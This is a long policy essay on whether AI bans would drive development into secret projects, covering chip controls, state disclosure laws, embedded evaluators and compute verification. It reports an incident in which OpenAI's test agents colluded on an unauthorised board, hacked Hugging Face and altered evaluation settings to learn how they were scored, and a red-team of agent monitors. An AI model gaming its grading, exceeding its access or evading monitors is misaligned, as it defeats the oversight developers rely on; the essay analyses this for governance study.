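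In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, published grades that a panel of experts had given eight companies for their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, DeepSeek and Z.ai a D, and Alibaba a D−. The grades depend heavily on what each company discloses, so a company that tests its models but says little about it will do badly. DeepSeek has disclosed some of its testing, including safety evaluations of its R1 model in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper in September 2025.

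Chinese law is a more likely influence on the gap than the chip controls. Regulators require developers to test public chatbots for forbidden political content, and the companies have put considerable effort into that. The chip controls could still have caused the gap, since a company short of compute may prefer to use it for training instead of testing, and one that is falling behind may cut corners to catch up. But most safety tests take far less compute than training, and Meta and xAI, two American companies whose supply no export control limits, also received a D.

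The same companies can't be compared before and after the controls, because hardly any company in either country was publishing safety tests for dangerous capabilities when the controls began, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The evidence therefore shows that the two countries' companies differ in how careful they are, but gives little reason to attribute the difference to American pressure. It is also a poor guide to how a covert laboratory would behave, since these developers work in public and want foreign customers.

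### Slower developers and a less visible supply

Chinese developers' continued preference for foreign chips is the best evidence that the controls slowed them. CNAS looked at 22 notable models built entirely in China whose training hardware was publicly known, and found that only two had used Chinese chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had an interest in saying so, but companies would not pay smugglers' prices for Nvidia chips if they had an equally good legal supply.

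*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, most of them weaker. CSIS expects the controls to matter more over time. China can already gather about 100,000 chips in one place, enough to match the largest American training runs when the paper was written. But if training a leading model takes millions of chips by 2030, smuggled and weaker chips will no longer be enough. That prediction depends on training runs continuing to grow at the same pace, and CSIS also expects China to look for methods that need less compute.

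Slower progress in China does not necessarily mean less danger overall. The controls left American projects, which are the closest to any dangerous capability, free to continue. A longer lead over China might let American companies take more care, as it does for the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but most of these companies are also racing one another.

China also makes its own AI chips. CSIS projected that Huawei would produce 1.9 million of them in 2024 and 2025. Outsiders struggle to check such figures because China does not publish its factories' output or the share of chips that work. CSIS predicts that China will conceal its weaknesses and its large computing sites, and that the United States may learn of major advances one or two years late. This forecast describes what a sensible Chinese planner would do, not something that has happened.

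Nvidia is outside China and knows who first bought its chips. When the American government wanted to know where Megaspeed's chips were, Nvidia could count them, though imperfectly. Nobody outside China can do that with Huawei's chips. Chips rented abroad were even easier to watch, but the November rule closes much of that trade. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may respond by moving their training into China and running the finished models overseas. The rule therefore risks depriving American officials of the kind of view that Taiwan's civilian nuclear program gave them, although it also takes away compute that Chinese developers were using.

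However, the controls did not create China's desire to make its own chips. The government had made domestic chip production a national goal by 2015, and Huawei launched a chip for training AI in 2019. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted imports. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States permitted their sale. Free trade would probably have left Huawei with fewer customers and less money to improve its chips, but China would still have paid for a domestic industry.

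The United States also restricts the machines that China needs to make advanced chips. The chip controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, while the machine controls have made it harder for Huawei to supply them. If the machine controls work, the domestic supply could stay small for years, though outsiders cannot count it. If they fail, the chip controls will have helped to build an industry that no foreign supplier can cut off.

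## How open lawful AI projects are

The argument that a ban would push AI work into hiding assumes that outsiders can see a good deal of that work now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run declared programs with known offices and products that anyone can test, but much of what would help outsiders judge the danger, including basic facts, is confidential. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an assessment by CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, gave OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires its training data. OpenAI had said only that the data came from the public internet, partners, users, and its own trainers and researchers.

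### What state laws make companies disclose

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required certain developers of the most powerful, or "frontier", AI models to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office assessments of catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company governs its internal use of its own models (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (the law firm ZwillGen).

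Much of the remaining information goes only to officials. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. According to a legislative analysis, lawmakers also amended the bill to remove risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. Companies instead send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months. The same amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on incidents.

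New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the public will not see those reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For the smallest of these companies, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

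New York is still building its capacity to enforce the law. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

California and New York rely mainly on what companies write about themselves. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

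Britain has no comparable law, although its AI Security Institute is one of the leading government testing bodies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). A British minister nevertheless told Parliament on 3 December that the institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since the institute may have tested other models, but they show that a company's cooperation on one model does not guarantee its cooperation on the next.

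### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals.

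Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can redact confidential information.

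METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November. METR's staff had spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

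Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between safety and capabilities.

The chair of the British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused. Writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the missing material could speed up other developers, and added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Protecting a trade secret is a good reason not to publish the material, but a weaker reason to withhold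 it from legislators who offer to keep it confidential.

Even with the redactions, METR told the public something that Anthropic had not. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but only someone with access to both versions could show how close the estimate was to two.

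OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Under its terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

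Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff have six weeks, OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more access, and Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's. They can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about it. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

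| Information | Public | State officials | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, sometimes with redactions | Same | Same, with some internal documents |
| Serious incidents | Anonymised yearly report in California from 2027 | Company reports in California, and in New York from 2027 | Depends on the agreement |
| Risks from internal use | Whatever the company or its evaluators may publish | Confidential summaries in California | Partial access at Anthropic and OpenAI |
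| Behaviour of unreleased models | Very little | Mainly company summaries | Some direct testing |

The evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for this work, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of the METR team working there, who declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists assessments of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. METR could test those models because the developers had published the weights, but the tests told it little about what was happening inside the companies.

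### Research that never leaves the company

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model before release or without any release. In late November a British MP asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. Such a pause keeps the model from customers but doesn't necessarily stop the company's own researchers from using it.

Testing a model shortly before release is too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model still in internal use that tampers with its successor's training. California's quarterly summaries and the British committee's list of gaps in the law both cover internal use, but neither lets the public learn what the newest models are doing.

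*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company could hide much more. In its scenario, AI systems take over most AI research, and each generation helps build a better one until they surpass people at everything of interest. The company might hide this to discourage competitors from racing, to keep spies from stealing the models, or because it fears that the government would shut it down or take it over. Only the last motive is a reaction to possible suppression, since the other two would exist even if nobody had ever proposed a ban.

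Large secret projects usually need many people, and any of them may talk. If AI did most of the work, a small group could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company could monitor those workers much more closely than it could monitor human staff. The post considers five obstacles:

- **Staff.** Researchers might warn the public. But outsiders have heard so many extravagant claims about AI that they might dismiss a warning without documents to support it.
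- **Power.** Satellites can see a huge data centre, but its appearance does not reveal whether it is serving customers or running experiments.
- **Customers.** Training powerful models might depend on what a company learns from its customers, so it would have to keep offering them an up-to-date model.
- **Foreign spies.** Other countries' intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway, so a government would have less reason to press for secrecy.
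- **Money.** Investors want to see products and growth. The post guesses at a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion, and notes that OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion. A company could also keep earning money from weaker models.

It concludes that such a secret takeoff is somewhat unlikely but plausible. A commenter replied that governments would at least know whom to watch, because so few companies could attempt one.

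The answer about power is the strongest, but it creates a problem for opponents of a ban, because a lawful company needs to hide only what it does with its computers, while a banned laboratory would also have to hide the computers. Biopreparat had a civilian drug industry as cover, and Taiwan's nuclear weapons program had nuclear power stations. A popular chatbot could provide the same cover for secret AI research, so leaving the declared industry alone would preserve the best cover available.

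The answer about staff is weaker, because an employee could take evidence to a regulator who already receives confidential reports and can ask for more, and would not have to persuade the public alone. The process has also not been entirely secret so far. METR's study publicly reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, the public learned this because Anthropic gave METR access, which no law described above would have required.

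### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The attack became public within weeks, and NPR had reported on it by 1 August. METR published its own account that month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored the agents.

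For a failure inside a private company's test, a lot of detail came out quickly, whereas Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat for over a decade. Part of the difference is that the agents attacked another company, which could notice the intrusion and had no reason to protect OpenAI. On 19 July five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Outsiders might never have heard about these actions on OpenAI's own computers if the company had kept quiet.

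OpenAI also did not see everything its agents did, and a disclosure law cannot obtain information that a company never collected. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring agents as it stood on 21 July. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways for an agent to escape notice and reports that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a major stage of training, when the tests began.

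It is doubtful whether the new laws would have required anyone to report the break-in. New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurts nobody could fall well short of both. California's definition of a critical safety incident also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but not when a test was designed to provoke that behaviour.

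Lawsuits may reveal more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI could have to hand over documents and its managers could have to testify, unless the case settles first.

### The June withdrawal order

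On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in Lawfare, describes the episode. This small act of suppression against a publicly known American developer worked immediately. Anthropic's customers would have noticed at once if it had disobeyed.

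The order stopped customers from using the models for nineteen days. It did not require Anthropic to delete them, and there is no public evidence of whether its own researchers kept using them. An export control mainly restricts what a company gives to foreigners, so it would not ordinarily stop American staff from running a model on American computers (though giving controlled technology to foreign employees can count as an export). If internal use did continue, the order left in place only the part of the project that outsiders couldn't test. That would not be displacement, though, because the internal use had been going on before the order.

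Nineteen days is also too short to show much about how developers would respond to a ban. Anthropic had good reason to wait because it could hope to get its products back, unlike a company facing permanent closure.

### How much openness a ban could destroy

Companies already conceal a good deal for commercial reasons. Anthropic, for example, said it made its redactions to avoid helping competitors. A ban that drove a company underground would therefore eliminate only the openness it has now, which is much less than the usual argument implies.

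Whether a ban reduces the danger can depend on how open lawful projects are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project which reaches a dangerous capability has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if no outsider intervenes. If outsiders would prevent one in ten of those catastrophes at a covert laboratory, the chance of catastrophe there (c′) is 0.27. If they would prevent nine in ten at a fully open company, the chance there (c) is 0.03. With the earlier chances of success (r = 0.9 and r′ = 0.4), a ban would then increase the danger if more than a quarter of the work continued in secret. But if outsiders would prevent only a third at a company as closed as today's, c is 0.2, and a ban would reduce the danger even if all the work continued in secret.

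That calculation leaves out any carelessness that secrecy causes inside the laboratory. Fear of discovery could raise c′, but c′ would have to exceed 0.45 before the second ban did harm.

The remaining openness is still useful. Officials know which companies to question, and employees who report a danger have some legal protection. Evaluators have read companies' internal documents and reported findings that were at least mildly embarrassing to them. A covert project would have no such outside scrutiny, and its staff might have to confess to a crime to warn anyone. However, most of the evaluators' access is voluntary and only a few months old, so companies could withdraw it even without a ban. Mandatory audits would make declared projects safer. They would also strengthen the case against driving those projects underground, because doing so would then sacrifice more oversight.

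## Proposals to halt AI development and the secret projects they might leave

A halt agreement would stop or cap the development of more capable AI in every country that joined it. Two detailed proposals are based on the expectation that some countries will sign and then cheat, and they include estimates of how much computing power a cheater could hide. These estimates give a figure for how much AI development could move underground, which arguments that suppression creates secret programs usually lack.

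### What the two proposals would stop

The stricter proposal, published in November 2025, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group of Yudkowsky and Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, according to the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, so the ceiling is about a twentieth of the compute used for a model that is now more than three years old. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still build narrow ones, such as software for self-driving cars.

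The draft would also forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the level where monitoring begins and about five years to reach the ceiling, so owners of small clusters who ignored the rules could make only slow progress.

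Further rules would restrict research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of making advanced AI safe.

The other proposal allows much more. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of what its writers think governments should do. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, stressed in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it is a proposal and not a prediction. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

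After a temporary shutdown, the two countries move almost all AI chips into licensed data centres, and each can send auditors to the other's sites. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training more capable systems there, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend years on safety research. Companies must publish their algorithms but may not release the weights of advanced models.

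In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains why it does not simply halt AI development. He argues that arms agreements tend to collapse, as the one with Iran did, and that a hidden project would get closer to success every year. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually allow an ordinary university laboratory to build dangerous AI. He concludes that a deal can provide a decade or two, and that people should use that time.

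### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors in them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Only two or three companies make the special memory the chips use. A follow-up post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that inspectors could install cameras in the factories, count components at each stage and check that workers destroy the defective ones. China's own chip factories complicate tracking, but either proposal would require China to admit inspectors to them.

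Chips that are already in use are harder to find. Investigators would start from the manufacturers' sales records and trace each batch to its current owner. This can fail, as it did at first when Nvidia looked for Megaspeed's chips. Outsiders also do not know how many chips Huawei has made. A government planning to cheat would presumably remove chips from the records before the agreement took effect.

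Investigators can also look for a secret project's power use. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Half a million H100 chips would need about 700 megawatts. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines needed for such a load, and electricity companies know where they deliver the power.

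But 10,000 H100s need only about 14 megawatts, which a large factory might use anyway. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt had improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that pace, the computing power of half a million H100s would need little more than 200 megawatts by 2029. A state could divide that computing power among several industrial or military sites, because developers can increasingly train one model across several data centres. Satellites and power records would therefore be good at ruling out a single giant site but much worse at finding ten modest ones.

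To find secret projects, the agreement would depend on informants, intelligence agencies and short-notice visits to undeclared sites, known as challenge inspections. This combination worked in Taiwan, but it would be weaker against China, which can refuse a visit with less serious consequences. A hidden data centre would also need far fewer staff than Biopreparat did, so there would be fewer potential defectors.

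### Watching the declared data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. Otherwise a country could run its secret project inside a declared data centre, as Iraqi scientists once did weapons work at a nuclear site that inspectors regularly visited.

The UN's scientific advisers, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), called computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI requires it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that governments could check some agreements with existing hardware, and that rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. That would require installing special monitoring devices and building a data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks. Harack was more pessimistic about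 detailed rules for mobile devices in weapons, which face severe political obstacles.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes one design for the monitoring devices. A tap on every cable between the data centre and the outside world computes a hash of the passing data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later choose some of these codes and demand the original data. A trusted facility then checks, without revealing the company's secrets, whether the work behind the data was allowed. This is meant to make it infeasible for a company to get the results of undeclared work out through the cables, but guards would still have to stop people from carrying them out on a disk.

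*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, warns that inspectors who checked only a model's total training FLOP, or the share of chips used for training, would miss covert development. It proposes recording individual computations and repeating some of them on independent machines to see whether the results match. A developer might also split a large run into pieces that each fall below a threshold. Seferis and Fist think cloud companies could probably detect this (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*).

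| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and counts in chip factories | New chips go to declared sites | Possible now |
| Sales records, power data and inspections | Where most existing chips are | Possible now, with gaps |
| Switching chips off | Nobody is using them | Possible now, but the chips do no useful work |
| Inspectors with constant physical access | What a declared site is running, roughly | Possible now, but intrusive |
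| Network taps and trusted checking centres | What a declared site is running, in detail | One to a few years of development |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips | The same, with fewer inspectors | Probably many years |

Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years, somewhat less than Harack's estimate. The group's list of unfinished work, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, includes equipment that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models, and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data. If governments wanted a halt next month, they would therefore have to rely on inspectors inside data centres and on switching off many chips.

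Close monitoring would also have a political drawback. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic points out that governments could read nearly everything that passes through an AI system, at a time when most business and political work would involve one. Plan A would reserve the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s worldwide for consumer services with a firm guarantee that nobody keeps the data. The scenario's writers replied that the plan would still work with far more private use. That may be true of the checks on training, but inspectors would have to take on trust what every exempted chip was doing.

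### Limits on research

MIRI's plan for policing research is much less developed than its plan for chips. MIRI acknowledges in its post that it has no working definition of the research it would ban and hasn't settled how to verify compliance. Its ideas include interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing foreign auditors inside AI companies. American nuclear power stations provide a precedent for the auditors, since each has two resident government inspectors. The AI companies would be allowed to sell products based on existing models but not to invent better ones.

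The main reason for optimism is that few people are involved. The top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred are essential to progress. According to a guess in the post, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. Governments can keep track of 500 people, but not the 70,000 or so who attend the leading AI conferences or the millions who know the basics.

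Inspectors would still have to recognise forbidden research when they saw it. The MIRI draft would have them compare the code of every monitored training run with a list of approved methods and treat an unfamiliar technique as evidence of a violation. This could work well on monitored chips, but a covert project would test its methods on hidden chips.

### How much would stay hidden

The same MIRI writer expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones, and guesses that they will miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e. Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The scenario itself depicts a Chinese covert project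 with about 500,000 H100e, in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

Alexander gives what looks like a different figure, that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of chips. The numbers fit together once they are all in the same units:

| Estimate | Hidden H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI writer, low | 10,000 | 0.05% of about 22 million (end of 2025) |
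| MIRI writer, high | 500,000 | 2.3% of about 22 million |
| Plan A, low | 200,000 | 0.1% of 200 million (start of 2029) |
| Plan A, as in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% of 200 million |
| Plan A, median | 1.5 million | 0.75% of 200 million |
| Plan A, high | 2.8 million | 1.4% of 200 million |
| Alexander's remainder | 3 million | 1.5% of 200 million |

Alexander's remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of Plan A's interval, so it describes a bad case rather than the expected one. The scenario's 500,000 hidden chips are well below the team's median of 1.5 million, but that median does not account for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. The table also shows that half a million hidden chips would have been more than 2 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025 but would be a negligible share by 2029.

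These shares are far smaller than the displacement under the American chip controls, where smuggling replaced perhaps a fifth of the computing power that China was denied. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e exceeds the MIRI writer's highest guess. The comparison is a little unfair to the proposals, because smuggled chips are hidden from American officials but not from the Chinese government, which would have to declare them under a halt agreement. Still, Plan A's estimate depends on the United States carrying out the policy competently, and the American record on chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt that it would.

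Hidden stocks of chips should shrink as the chips wear out. The MIRI post says there are no good estimates of how fast this happens, while a commenter on Plan A thought most chips would fail after about five years. If so, a ten-year project would also need a secret source of new chips while inspectors were counting the factories' output.

### What half a million chips could do

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 500,000 H100e would supply in one year

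500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

In a year, the hidden project could do about 300 times as much computation as it took to train GPT-4. For a more recent comparison, suppose a developer had used all of Colossus for three months in 2025. Its 300 megawatts would run about 214,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, enough for a training run of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The hidden project could do nine runs of that size a year. Companies seldom disclose how much compute they use for their newest models, and the largest runs of 2026 may well be bigger.

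The project could also reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP every 83 minutes. With 10,000 chips, the low end of MIRI's guess, it would need three days. Any realistic inspection system would leave cheaters with enough chips to break the rules. The proposals therefore depend on the claim that superintelligence takes far more chips than a cheater could hide.

Plan A predicts that the covert project in its scenario would take more than a decade to build superintelligence. One reader was baffled that a hidden laboratory would need so long, since the pause begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

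The team answers that most of the work consists of experiments, which need chips. About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario go to AI research. A team member, commenting under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, said that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. If the comment refers to the scenario's 500,000 chips, a leading company would have had about 15 million. The hidden laboratory's 6 × 10^27 FLOP a year would have to cover experiments, failed runs, the AI systems that help with the research, and the final training.

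A rough check gives a similar answer. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the team estimates that ten times as much computing power makes the final stage of AI progress about five times faster. At the same rate, 30 times less computing power would make it about 11 times slower, so a year of work would take eleven years. With the median diversion of 1.5 million chips, the gap would be tenfold and the work would take five years. The expected decade therefore depends heavily on how well the inspectors do in the first few months.

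The same team member gave such a project about a 10 percent chance of building, undetected and before 2040, AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all mental work. In the earlier arithmetic, this makes r′ about 0.1. If r is 0.9 without a deal, then even if a secret project were certain to go ahead, it would have to be more than nine times as likely to end in catastrophe as a declared one for the deal to increase the danger. Somebody who thinks declared projects have a 5 percent chance of catastrophe could believe that a secret one is that much more dangerous. MIRI cannot, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone whether it is built openly or in secret.

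However, the 10 percent covers only the chance that a covert project succeeds while hidden. The team member also thought the deal was about 50 percent likely to dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040. If that happened, a covert project that had not yet finished would enter the new race with years of experience.

### Ways the decade could shrink

Better algorithms are the most obvious threat, because they work as well on hidden chips as on declared ones. Suppose someone finds a method that needs a tenth of the computing power, and only the hidden laboratory is free to use it. The thirtyfold gap then shrinks to threefold, and by the same rule of thumb the eleven years shrink to about two.

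Plan A would make such methods public. It requires companies to publish their algorithms, partly so that each country can see what the other is doing and partly because firms will invest less in discoveries they have to share. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, which the scenario concedes would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. American and Chinese leaders argue about the method and eventually ban its use, but by then it is public.

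The team hopes to limit the damage by having regulators steer companies towards progress that depends on scale, which would be of little use to a laboratory with few chips. Critics doubt that regulators can do this. One, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, imagined a small American agency trying to judge a vague Indian research paper while also handling complaints about bias and damage to fish, and guessed that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two. According to another commenter, one of the scenario's writers has since accepted that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation rather than publication.

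One commenter proposed keeping AI research secret, as the United States did with radar research after the Second World War. Each country would host foreign officials in its laboratories, but nobody could publish. Someone pointed out in reply that if officials in Washington and Beijing both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could secretly run it on a modest number of chips, and neither could be sure that the other was not doing so.

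Publication has an advantage that neither side of this exchange dwelt on, which is that a covert laboratory that can read everyone's algorithms can also read everyone's safety research, including why other developers rejected a dangerous method. Plan A's openness thus raises r′ and probably lowers c′. MIRI's restrictions do the reverse, which makes sense for people who think c′ is close to 1 anyway.

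Early evidence suggests that many discoveries would still be possible under chip limits. The MIRI post cites research on recent AI innovations, which found that about two thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide and about two thirds took less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments. The MIRI draft would allow anyone to use both amounts without monitoring, so its chip rules would block only about a third of such work. The post adds that many ideas still need testing at a large scale before anyone knows whether they matter. A Plan A commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The research and the commenter could both be right, because a method found with a few chips may save very little until someone applies it to thousands.

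AI systems that do research are a more pressing problem, because MIRI's case for policing a few hundred people assumes that people do the work. The MIRI post describes this prospect as a primary reason to reach an agreement soon, but says AI was not yet good enough to drive progress. METR's study of Anthropic showed that that assessment is already partly out of date.

A covert project staffed largely by AI would need fewer specialists, so fewer people could inform on it. Plan A replies that the best AI systems would run only in monitored data centres, where a request for help with forbidden research would attract attention. But developers have already published the weights of capable models such as Kimi K3, and nobody can monitor a copy that runs on hidden chips. Computing power would still limit the project, because its AI researchers and its experiments would have to share the same half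 million chips. Estimates of the number of hidden chips therefore matter more each year as AI replaces specialists.

A late start makes all of this worse. An elevenfold slowdown gives governments eleven years if they act when superintelligence is a year away, but less than three if they wait until it is three months away. The stock of chips would also have grown from 22 million H100e to 200 million or more, so the same 1 percent evasion would leave two million hidden chips instead of 220,000.

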